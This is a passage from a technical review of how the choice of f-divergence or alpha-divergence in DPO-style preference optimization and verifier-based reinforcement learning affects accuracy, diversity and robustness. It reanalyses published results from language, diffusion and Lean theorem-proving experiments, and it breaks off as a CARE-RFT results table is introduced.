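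and with the alpha-divergence it becomes

( 1 − (1 − ε)^α q^(1−α) − ε^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

As α approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, this tends to −log q, which is DPO. As α approaches 0 it tends to

q log( q/(1 − ε) ) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/ε )

which is EXO, the method that Ji and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO.

For every α, the loss depends on the policy only through log u_w − log u_l. It therefore pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with equal force, and it is as indifferent as DPO to a decline in both. What α changes is how much each pair counts. Without the common factor β, and with ε = 0.001, the size of the push is:

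| Predicted probability of the recorded choice, q | α = 0 (EXO) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (DPO with ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

A pair that the policy gets badly wrong has the most influence at α = 1 and almost none near α = 0, where undecided pairs count for much more. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, adapt the α = 0 loss to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They show that this loss is convex only over an interval of margins, but argue that the interval is wide enough in practice because training starts at a margin of zero and moves towards the optimum. A mislabelled pair does less harm near α = 0, but a genuine preference that the policy gets badly wrong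 also has less influence, and the loss alone provides no way to distinguish the two.

The parameter also matters when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer A to B and the dataset records each vote separately. The loss then averages over two opposite targets, and the best q for A satisfies

q/(1 − q) = ( ( 0.6(1 − ε)^α + 0.4ε^α ) / ( 0.6ε^α + 0.4(1 − ε)^α ) )^(1/α)

With ε = 0.001, the fitted q is 60% at α = 1, 68% at α = 0.5, 79% at α = 0.1 and 80% in the limit α = 0. DPO (α = 1) therefore reproduces the vote, while EXO (α = 0) exaggerates the majority. Han and colleagues use β = 0.5 with preference pairs. At that value, if A and B are equally likely under the reference model, the resulting policy produces A 69% of the time at α = 1 and 94% at α = 0. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ raises q at α = 0 from 80% to 94%, so a constant introduced to avoid infinities partly determines how narrow the policy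 becomes.

In f-DPO the loss is −log σ(m) for every α, so if 60% of annotators prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of that preference is 60%. The choice of α only changes which policy gives that prediction.

### Which KL does DPO minimize?

Wang and colleagues associate DPO with reverse KL, and Ji and colleagues associate it with forward KL. They are describing different pairs of distributions:

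| Source | Divergence that the source links to DPO | Its name in the source | Its usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | KL(π ‖ ref), the penalty | reverse KL | reverse KL |
| Ji and colleagues | KL(π★ ‖ π), the distance to the best policy | forward KL | forward KL |
| Han and colleagues | KL(π★ ‖ π), the distance to the best policy | reverse KL | forward KL |
| Li and colleagues | KL(target ‖ model) over whole denoising paths | forward KL | forward KL |

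The first row describes the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, and π★ is the best policy under that objective. The other rows describe how the loss measures a policy that has not reached π★. Both descriptions can be true of the same loss, which is why DPO is at α = 0 in f-DPO but at α = 1 in f-PO. EXO has a reverse KL in both the objective and the loss's measure of the policy. The third and fourth rows differ only in name, although Han, Xu and Ermon co-wrote both papers.

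Ji and colleagues prove the claim about forward KL only for a generalized form of DPO, in which a reward model supplies graded labels for K answers drawn from the supervised model and K grows without limit. Ordinary DPO uses one recorded choice between two answers, which may come from other models. Li and colleagues' result for images also assumes many samples, and the loss people use in practice for diffusion models works on single denoising steps, which gives only an upper bound on the loss for the whole path.

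The theorem also compares distributions that differ from π★ and π. For DPO's loss, the target is proportional to ref · exp(r), and the policy enters as π^β · ref^(1−β), a blend of the policy and the reference model. In the first section's example of a 60% majority for answer A, π★ at β = 0.1 produces A 98% of the time, but the target in this forward KL gives A only 60%. The divergence is zero exactly when π = π★, but elsewhere it differs from KL(π★ ‖ π) and averages over a much broader distribution.

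Ji and colleagues tested for the predicted mass-covering behavior in a sentiment task where they knew the true reward. For one film-review prompt, they sampled 256 answers from the supervised model and compared the probability each trained policy assigned them with their probability under the optimal policy. EXO closely matched the optimal policy on answers that were likely under the supervised model, whereas DPO assigned too much probability to unlikely ones. This is the pattern expected from forward KL, but one prompt is weak evidence about DPO in general.

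Xiao and colleagues also class DPO as forward KL, but cite other work that finds it mode-seeking. DPO's treatment of rejected answers may partly explain this behaviour. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood also minimizes a forward KL, but it only raises the probability of sampled answers, whereas half of each DPO update lowers the probability of an answer. If β were 1 and the average ran over unlimited answers from the reference model, this downward push would cancel out, leaving the same gradient as weighted maximum likelihood. With two answers at a time, it does not cancel, and it can move probability far from both. DPO's loss is therefore a forward KL in an idealized limit, but that does not mean a policy trained on pairs will be broad.

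### Alphas that are something else

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *α-DPO*, propose a method whose name suggests DPO with an alpha-divergence, but their α is not the parameter of any divergence. They start from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO takes the average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the preferred answer to win by a fixed amount γ. In α-DPO the required amount varies from pair to pair. With z for SimPO's reward gap, the loss is

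−log σ( z − γ − αM )

where M is DPO's margin for the pair, β(log u_w − log u_l), standardized over the dataset. Wu and colleagues derive this by replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution multiplied by (π/ref)^α, so their α is an exponent on the ratio, which adds to the resemblance. But training treats M as a constant and sends no gradient through it. Raising α therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy already separates well relative to the reference model, and no factor u^(−α) appears anywhere.

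Li and colleagues write α for the small label share that Han and colleagues call ε. Han and colleagues call the alpha-divergence version of their method α-PO, which differs from α-DPO by one letter. Setting the parameter to zero distinguishes the three similarly named losses: f-DPO with an alpha-divergence becomes DPO, α-PO becomes EXO, and α-DPO becomes SimPO.

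## Measured trade-offs on preference data

Wang and colleagues ran the first sweep over divergences on preference pairs in 2023, using two small language models, GPT-2-large for film reviews and Pythia 2.8B for dialogue. Researchers usually cite these experiments as evidence that moving from reverse to forward KL increases diversity but reduces alignment.

### Film reviews

In the first experiment, the policy writes film reviews in the style of IMDB, and a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward, so the reward a policy obtains can be measured. At β = 0.1, the predictive entropy of f-DPO was lowest with reverse KL, followed by Jensen–Shannon, the alpha-divergences, and then forward KL.

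Wang and colleagues published these results as curves of reward against entropy, without a table of numbers. Since they kept the penalty coefficient β fixed, the points on each curve presumably come from different stages of training. If so, the curves compare the policies' training paths at that one value, and a reverse KL policy with a larger β might have kept more entropy at the same reward.

f-DPO also obtained more reward than PPO for a given divergence from the reference model, even though PPO trained directly on the true reward. The comparison used four penalty coefficients for PPO, ranging from 0.01 to 0.3.

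### Dialogue

For dialogue, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia on Anthropic HH, a public set of human comparisons between assistants' answers. They then sampled 25 answers to each test prompt, always choosing among the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. At a sampling temperature of 1, they report:

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Correct pairs, if out of 256 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
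| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 172 | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 171 | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 153 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 158 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 147 | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 139 | 13.01 |

The paper does not define accuracy. In standard DPO code, it is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. Because f′ is increasing for all six divergences, this equals the share of pairs with u_w > u_l. The calculation uses no generated text, so accuracy does not measure the reward the policy obtains, and a model that ranks pairs well may still write poor answers.

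Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256 to the precision given, which suggests a test on 256 pairs. The standard error of each figure would then be about 3 percentage points. Reverse KL beats Jensen–Shannon by one pair and forward KL by 33. The second gap is about three times the standard error of the difference, so accuracy probably does fall from one end of the range to the other.

However, it does not fall steadily. At this temperature, the model at α = 0.5 did better than the one at α = 0.3 on accuracy, entropy and all the n-gram measures, so on these figures α = 0.3 is not on the frontier between accuracy and diversity. But the two models differ by only five correct pairs, so this is weak evidence that 0.5 is the better setting.

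Entropy rises at every step from reverse to forward KL, but unevenly. Jensen–Shannon raises it by only 8% of the difference between the two, while α = 0.3 raises it by 79%. The small effect of Jensen–Shannon is consistent with its shape, which resembles reverse KL for answers that have become rarer.

### Did forward KL preserve diversity, or did the model learn less?

The forward KL model ranks 54.30% of pairs correctly, only 1.4 standard errors above chance. A model that learned almost nothing from the preferences would also keep most of its initial diversity. The paper gives no diversity scores for the reference model, so it is unclear how much of the forward KL model's higher entropy comes from weaker learning.

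Weaker learning at larger α is plausible under the f-DPO loss, because the policy can fit the preferences while changing less, and a few misranked pairs can dominate the updates.

Wang and colleagues do not give β for each row, but they took their training configuration from Rafailov and colleagues, which suggests they used one value throughout. If so, the rows differ in the strength of the penalty as well as its shape, and Jensen–Shannon's penalty is the weakest for small changes. A reverse KL run with a larger β would also stay closer to the reference model and would probably have more entropy and lower accuracy. The table gives only one point per divergence, so it does not show which divergence has the best frontier.

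### Changing the temperature has a larger effect

The appendix repeats the diversity measurements at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4. A lower self-BLEU and a higher distinct-2 both indicate more varied wording:

| Divergence | Self-BLEU at 0.6 | at 1.0 | at 1.4 | Distinct-2 at 0.6 | at 1.0 | at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.800 | 0.066 | 0.159 | 0.644 |
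| α = 0.3 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 0.199 | 0.695 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.669 |
| α = 0.7 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.202 | 0.666 |
| Forward KL | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.757 | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.708 |

Forward KL gives more varied wording than reverse KL at all three temperatures, but the ranking of the divergences between them changes with temperature. At 0.6, α = 0.5 has the highest distinct-2, and at 1.4, α = 0.7 has the lowest self-BLEU. Jensen–Shannon has a slightly higher self-BLEU than reverse KL at both 0.6 and 1.4.

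Raising the temperature of the reverse KL model from 1.0 to 1.4 more than quadruples its distinct-2. Switching to forward KL at a temperature of 1.0 raises it by only 39%. Self-BLEU also falls further when the temperature changes than when the divergence does. Anyone who wants more varied wording can therefore raise the sampling temperature instead of training another model.

A higher temperature is not necessarily the better method, because the answers at 1.4 may be much worse. Pairwise accuracy cannot detect such a loss of quality, because it does not depend on the sampling temperature. A useful comparison would adjust each model's temperature until their answers were equally good, and then compare diversity. Oddly, the self-BLEU results for reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon show less overlap between answers at 0.6 than at 1.0, although a lower temperature should make answers more alike.

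### GPT-4's verdict and calibration

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions. GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon model to the reverse KL model, although the reverse KL model had higher accuracy. The Jensen–Shannon model also beat the alpha-divergence model, which did slightly better than the forward KL model.

f-DPO did as well as or better than PPO models with the same type of penalty. But the models were weak by the standards of a chat assistant. In one published example, the f-DPO model repeated a sentence about ribosomes three times, and GPT-4 still rated its answer above PPO's.

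In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error grew during training, but less at larger β. They also prove that the difference in this error between two models is at most the average of 2√(2·KL) over prompts. Since calibration error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 on every prompt. Preference training can easily push the KL over whole answers beyond that value.

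### f-PO and the opposite position of DPO

Han and colleagues used the same base model, Pythia 2.8B, and the helpfulness part of the same dialogue dataset. As they raised α in f-PO, the win rate changed smoothly and peaked at α = 0.1. Of the six divergences they compared, the alpha-divergence at its best setting generally performed best, and the Jeffreys divergence was competitive.

GPT-4 judged one answer to each of 100 prompts, comparing it once with an answer from the supervised model and once with the preferred answer in the dataset. It saw each comparison in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. These are the win rates in per cent for models trained on preference pairs:

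| Loss | α in f-PO | Summaries, against supervised model | Summaries, against preferred answer | Dialogue, against supervised model | Dialogue, against preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXO | 0 | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| f-PO | 0.1 | 84.0 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 56.0 |
| DPO | 1 | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |

DPO is the most accurate model in Wang and colleagues' table but the worst in the f-PO comparison. These results are compatible because the two sweeps change different parts of the method, with DPO at α = 0 in f-DPO and at α = 1 in f-PO. Wang and colleagues also measure pairwise ranking, while the f-PO study measures the quality of generated answers.

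With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is 4 to 5 percentage points. The gap between f-PO and DPO in dialogue is far too large to be chance, but the 7.5-point gap between f-PO and EXO could be. Han and colleagues also chose α = 0.1 because it had the best result in their sweep, which favours f-PO, and they took the DPO and EXO figures from Ji and colleagues. The experiment therefore supports moving away from DPO's end of the range much more strongly than it supports α = 0.1 over α = 0.

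Changing the training data reduced DPO's disadvantage. In a second setup, each prompt had four answers from the supervised model, scored by a reward model. DPO's win rate against the supervised model in dialogue rose from 58.0% to 75.5%, compared with 83.5% for EXO and 85.0% for f-PO. Sampling 128 answers from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward did as well as any of these methods, at 86.0%, without training the policy.

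None of these tests measured diversity. A judge who sees only one answer per prompt cannot tell whether the policy has stopped producing other good answers, and may well favour a policy that concentrates on the answer most people prefer.

### The best α moves to the other end

Han and colleagues then tuned f-PO on larger models, replacing DPO's log ratios with SimPO's reward. This is how it compared with SimPO on two benchmarks in which a model judges open-ended answers (win rates in per cent, with a correction for answer length on AlpacaEval 2):

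| Starting model | Tuned α | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, f-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, f-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.99 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.925 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.99 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.99 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

The best α had moved from 0.1 to almost 1. At α = 1 without label smoothing, this loss is SimPO. At α = 0.99, with the label smoothing ε = 0.001 from the earlier experiments, the push on a pair differs from that at α = 1 by less than 1% when the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of one half, and is about 6% weaker when that probability is one in a thousand. So small a change seems unlikely to raise the Arena-Hard score of the Llama base model by 4.8 points on its own. Han and colleagues reported the best of several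 α values and took SimPO's scores from the SimPO paper, so selection and differences between training runs may explain part of the gain.

The model, the data, the reward formula, β and the evaluation all changed between the two sets of experiments, so it is unclear which of them shifted the best α. But the α of 0.1 from the first set does not hold as a general recommendation, because it was at the wrong end of the range in the second.

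Of the language-model studies discussed here, only f-DPO reports both preference accuracy and diversity at several values of α on preference data, and its largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. Two later papers have similar names but do not report this comparison. *AlphaDPO* (2024), the retitled version of Wu and colleagues' paper, reports up to 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but its α sets a margin instead of selecting a divergence. Wang's APO varies an alpha-divergence on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, but trains on mathematics problems instead of preference pairs.

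### Jensen–Shannon in image generation

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, applied f-DPO's penalties to Stable Diffusion v1-5, a text-to-image model. They used a training method that compares images at each denoising step, and evaluated the results on 400 prompts. The choice of divergence hardly affected two measures of how well an image matched its prompt. Jensen–Shannon came first on all four of the other measures, which estimate how much people would like the image.

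ImageReward and the aesthetics score in the table are two of those four. CLIP similarity measures how alike images are in a neural network's representations, so a lower value means more variety. LPIPS measures perceptual distance, so a higher value means more variety.

| Penalty | ImageReward | Aesthetics | CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.173 | 5.648 | 0.7994 | 0.6306 |
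| Reverse KL | 0.619 | 5.812 | 0.8457 | 0.6092 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.561 | 5.827 | 0.8431 | 0.6308 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.622 | 5.755 | 0.8390 | 0.6208 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.491 | 5.769 | 0.8385 | 0.6387 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.561 | 5.821 | 0.8416 | 0.6270 |
| Forward KL | 0.551 | 5.844 | 0.8435 | 0.6202 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.631 | 5.884 | 0.8474 | 0.6204 |

Jensen–Shannon's lead over reverse KL is small on most measures. Its ImageReward is 0.012 higher, and scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 across prompts. If we treat the two averages as independent, the difference is a fifth of its standard error. The difference is half a standard error or less on two of the other measures and about two standard errors on aesthetics. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise, but Sun and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations.

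They call Jensen–Shannon the best compromise because it also equals or beats reverse KL on most of eight diversity measures. That result depends on what counts as diversity. Jensen–Shannon has the highest CLIP similarity of all the trained models, so it is the least varied on the measure closest to content. Two of the measures on which it leads or nearly ties with reverse KL are entropies of the pixels within an image. These reflect the detail in each image, so a set of nearly identical, detailed images would score well.

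Every trained model has a higher CLIP similarity than the original, although most pixel-level measures moved towards more variety. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less variety in the main subject and more in detail and structure. Post-training similarly made the wording of Olmo 3's creative writing more varied and its meaning less so.

The alpha-divergences trade image variety against reward and prompt match, but the trade-off does not follow the order of α. Of the trained models, α = 0.6 has the most variety on five of the six measures that compare images, including the two in the table. It also has the lowest ImageReward and the poorest match to the prompt. Forward KL, supposedly the most mass-covering penalty, produces less variety than α = 0.6 on all five measures. Each setting was trained only once, so some of this irregularity may be noise.

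Sun and colleagues attribute Jensen–Shannon's success to its smoother loss surface. They plotted that surface at β = 10 but do not give the β used in training. They use the f-DPO generator, so Jensen–Shannon's weaker penalty at equal β could also explain its lead.

### Mislabelled pairs

Preference data contain errors and disagreements, and a larger α in a target-matching loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. In *α-DPO: Robust Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models via α Divergence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that existing DPO objectives for diffusion models are equivalent to minimizing a forward KL, and they blame its mass-covering nature for the objectives' sensitivity to mislabelled pairs. They instead use an alpha-divergence that is more mode-seeking and limits the influence of outliers. Their claim concerns the distance to a target,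 as in f-PO. It does not show that a forward KL penalty for leaving the reference model would be sensitive in the same way.

The design and results described here come from PaperNotes, a website that summarizes research papers. The training data were 851,293 image pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of human choices. Li, Yang and colleagues swapped the labels of 20% of the pairs before training SDXL, a larger image model than Stable Diffusion v1-5. Their method reached an ImageReward score of 1.001, compared with 0.910 for DPO and 0.921 for Hölder-DPO, the best of three noise-resistant variants. The untrained model scored 0.723, so DPO still improved the model despite the swapped labels. With 40% of the labels swapped, the model trained with their method still beat the untrained model in 62.0% of image comparisons scored by ImageReward, while most of the other methods fell below 50%.

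On the original labels, the new method scored 1.054, compared with 0.973 for DPO and 1.030 for rDPO, an existing method that corrects for a known rate of wrong labels. The new method changes the divergence and also adjusts α for each pair during training, based on the model's confidence in the label. With α fixed, its best score was 1.019. Changing the divergence therefore accounts for a little more than half of the gain over DPO, but the method beats rDPO only when it also adjusts α.

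The direction of α in this method is uncertain. According to PaperNotes, α = 1 gives forward KL and α = 0 gives reverse KL, and low-confidence pairs receive a smaller α to reduce their influence. However, the loss in the same summary becomes DPO-like as α approaches 0. With that loss, the adjustment would leave low-confidence pairs with almost their full influence and reduce the influence of pairs the model already ranks correctly. Anyone reusing the method should check the sign and exponents in the released code.

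PaperNotes also points out that the experiments don't measure whether mode-seeking reduced image diversity. Li and colleagues, who trained diffusion models with the α = 0 loss, claim that it improved diversity as well as automatic and human ratings. If that holds up, minimizing reverse KL to the target need not reduce diversity compared with DPO, even though it is mode-seeking.

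## Measured trade-offs in reinforcement learning and distillation

Studies on preference data rarely measure reward and diversity together. On problems whose answers a program can check, pass@1 measures precision and pass@k at large k measures coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep of α on such problems, using their method, α-DPG.

### How α-DPG trains a policy

The target for each problem is the reference model restricted to correct answers:

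target(y|x) = ref(y|x) · v(y, x) / Z(x)

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and Z(x) is the probability that the reference model answers the problem correctly. The policy generates several answers, a verifier checks them, and each answer gets a pseudo-reward. With α on the f-DPO scale, this is

min( ( target(y|x) / π(y|x) )^α − 1, 10 )

Training compares each answer's pseudo-reward with the average for the other answers to the same problem, and makes the answer more probable if its own is higher. Incorrect answers always get −1. For correct answers, the pseudo-reward depends on whether the policy already produces them too often or too rarely:

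| Answer | α = 0.005 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, 100 times too common | −0.02 | −0.68 | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| Correct, at its target probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 100 times too rare | 0.02 | 2.16 | 10 (capped) | 10 (capped) |

At α = 0.005, every correct answer gets a pseudo-reward of about 0 and every incorrect one gets −1. This is the usual reward of 1 or 0 shifted down by 1, so training is almost the same as REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. With forward KL, a correct answer that the policy heavily overproduces gets nearly the same pseudo-reward as an incorrect one, which stops the policy from concentrating on it.

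A larger α also gives more weight to hard problems. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so target/π is 1/Z for every correct answer. The average push towards correct answers over the policy's samples is then proportional to Z^(1−α), ignoring the cap. For a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time, Z^(1−α) is 0.05 near reverse KL, 0.47 at α = 0.75, and 1 with forward KL, where it doesn't depend on difficulty.

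Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z during training from four answers per problem; an estimate from 128 answers gave no clear advantage. If the four answers are the same ones that receive the pseudo-rewards, the estimated target/π cannot exceed 4, so the cap of 10 never applies. Yet they report that training without the cap is unstable at α = 0.5 and above (0.5 and below on their scale), so much larger ratios evidently occurred, and the code may estimate Z differently.

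### Why the sweep stops just short of reverse KL

The smallest α in the sweep is 0.001 (0.999 on the paper's scale). At α = 0, the divergence would be KL(π ‖ target), which is infinite for every language model because each gives some probability to answers that the target excludes, so it cannot be used to rank policies.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Dymetman, who also co-wrote the α-DPG paper, examines training that approaches this target indirectly. Expected reward alone cannot select the target, because a policy that always repeats one correct answer earns the same perfect score as a policy that keeps all of them. Adding a reverse KL penalty with weight β breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy π★ converges to the target and KL(target ‖ π★) falls to zero, but KL(π★ ‖ target) is infinite at every positive β.

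Problems arise when the policy cannot match π★. In one of Dymetman's examples, a base model gives five answers the probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and only the first three are correct. The target is therefore (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). One candidate policy reproduces the target's proportions among the correct answers but is wrong 7% of the time. The other, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is wrong only 2% of the time but rarely gives two of the correct answers.

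With a reverse KL penalty, the second, concentrated policy has the higher penalized reward whenever β is below about 0.064. At that β, π★ assigns less than one six-millionth of its probability to incorrect answers, so it is almost identical to the target. The concentrated policy still scores higher because its gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, which is very small at this β. Forward KL to the target is much lower for the broad policy, at 0.07 against 0.91 for the concentrated one. With the alpha-divergence, the broad policy is closer to the target for any α above about 0.08.

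Dymetman concludes that lowering β makes a limited policy concentrate on ever fewer of the correct answers, and illustrates this with a small autoregressive model. The mechanism is sound, but it depends on a trade-off between accuracy and breadth among the policies that training can reach. The trade-off would not apply to a policy that could become both more accurate and broader, and the argument alone does not establish how often it applies to large language models.

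### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG in Lean, a proof assistant that automatically checks formal mathematical proofs. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so pass@k is more meaningful here than on problems with short numerical answers, which a model can guess. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. Of 10,000 problems known to be solvable, they kept 200 for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using four answers to each of 128 problems. Each model then wrote 256 proofs per test problem.

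Most of the baselines are variants of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. One has no KL penalty, and another has a strong reverse KL penalty with β = 0.1. A third gives extra reward for unlikely correct proofs, and a fourth optimizes pass@k directly. ReMax, RLOO and GPG are related policy-gradient methods without a KL penalty.

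The last column below gives the Shannon entropy of the premises (the lemmas and theorems) that the proofs cite. A higher value indicates more variety.

| Model | α in the paper | α here | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| α-DPG | 0 | 1 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG | 0.25 | 0.75 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
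| α-DPG | 0.75 | 0.25 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α-DPG | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG | 0.96 | 0.04 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG | 0.97 | 0.03 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| α-DPG | 0.995 | 0.005 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 2.59 |
| α-DPG | 0.999 | 0.001 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |
| Pass@k training | – | – | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | – | – | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, credit for unlikely proofs | – | – | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
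| ReMax | – | – | 69.5 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| GRPO, no penalty | – | – | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GPG | – | – | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |

As α falls from 1 to 0.001 in α-DPG, pass@1 rises by about ten percentage points, pass@256 falls by 6.5, and the proofs draw on a narrower set of premises. The α = 0.75 model has the best coverage of all models tested. It starts almost six points behind the GRPO variant that rewards unlikely proofs, but is ahead from four attempts onwards. α-DPG becomes more precise than ordinary GRPO at α = 0.03, but it matches GPG, the most precise baseline, only at α = 0.005 or less.

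The differences in coverage are small in absolute terms. The α = 0.75 model solved 177 of the 200 problems at least once, compared with 173 for the reference model and 162 for GRPO. It lost three problems that the reference model could solve and gained seven, a split that chance could easily produce. Its lead of 15 problems over GRPO is better evidence. Pass@256 is noisy here, since the nearly identical settings α = 0.04 and α = 0.03 differ by nine problems, more than twice the gap between the best model and the reference model. Premise entropy falls more regularly and is the clearer sign that α affects diversity.

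Reinforcement learning with either GRPO or α-DPG at α = 0.001 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, with at least 80% of attempts correct. But the trained models could no longer solve many of the problems that the reference model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, even with 256 attempts. On one test problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

These results do not establish that a different divergence is needed. GRPO with an ordinary reverse KL penalty (β = 0.1) already recovers most of the lost coverage and scores within about 1.5 points of the α = 0.75 model on both measures. The table includes only two values of β for GRPO, 0 and 0.1, against thirteen values of α in the full sweep, and intermediate values of β might give a similar frontier. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, changing α or β in a penalty produces the same set of optimal policies,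 so showing that α offers something more would require a full sweep of β. The variant with credit for unlikely proofs, which changes the reward instead of the divergence, also matches the coverage at α = 0.1 with slightly higher precision.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one task and one family of models. They also leave open whether α affects the path of training or the best policy the network can represent, and they suggest changing α during training to find out.

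### Forward KL as rehearsal

Kruszewski and colleagues use no separate reward because the verifier's judgements are part of the target. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the reward and use forward KL or Jensen–Shannon to preserve what the model could already do. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the reference model answer each training prompt several times. It puts the prompts that the model nearly always gets right in one set and the rest in another. The reference model then answers each prompt in the first set once more, and the method stores that answer if it is correct.

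Training uses a different loss for each set. On the harder prompts, the policy maximizes reward with no KL penalty. On the mastered prompts, it only minimizes a divergence from the reference model, computed on the stored answers. The penalized objective instead trades reward against divergence on every answer.

With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer is log ref − log π. The first term is fixed, so training raises the probability of the stored answer, as supervised fine-tuning does. Li and colleagues describe this as a form of experience replay, in which a model trains on old examples alongside new ones. Using stored answers also reduces the compute needed for training, because the reference model doesn't have to run alongside the policy.

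Jensen–Shannon works quite differently on stored answers. Under forward KL, the upward push on an answer's log-probability is always 1, even after the policy has made the answer more common than it was under the reference model. The Jensen–Shannon push is

−(u/2) · log( 2u / (1 + u) )

which is zero at u = 1 and negative above it, so the loss pulls the answer back to its original probability. The push never exceeds about 0.12. It also fades once the policy has largely forgotten an answer, to 0.02 at u = 0.01 and 0.0002 at a log ratio of −10. If u is the ratio for the whole answer, as in the published formula, Jensen–Shannon rehearsal can help to retain an answer but can hardly recover one. Forward KL can do both, but with only one stored answer per prompt, it may teach the policy to repeat that answer.

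Li and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing SQL database queries. They report that DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO. Models trained with reverse KL or no KL penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with reverse KL did worse than those trained with no penalty. In example solutions, the forward KL model used several styles, while the reverse KL model used only one.

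These findings support rehearsal more directly than any particular divergence. Compared with ordinary GRPO, DPH-RL changes the direction of KL, limits the divergence to mastered prompts and adds stored correct answers. Applying reverse KL to the same mastered prompts would separate the effect of KL direction from the effect of limiting the divergence to those prompts. Li and colleagues also prove a better lower bound on improvement during training, but the extra term depends on the stored answers being better on average than the current policy's, and that advantage can be close to zero on prompts the policy has already mastered.

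### Skewed reverse KL: accuracy and calibration

In CARE-RFT, Li and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin replace a reverse KL penalty with a skewed one. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, using GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. For each algorithm, they compared no penalty, reverse KL with β = 0.04, and skewed reverse KL with the same β and a skew weight of s = 0.8.

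They scored mathematics by pass@4. For factual reliability they used TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. To measure calibration, they sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and took the share that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence. These are the results with GRPO:

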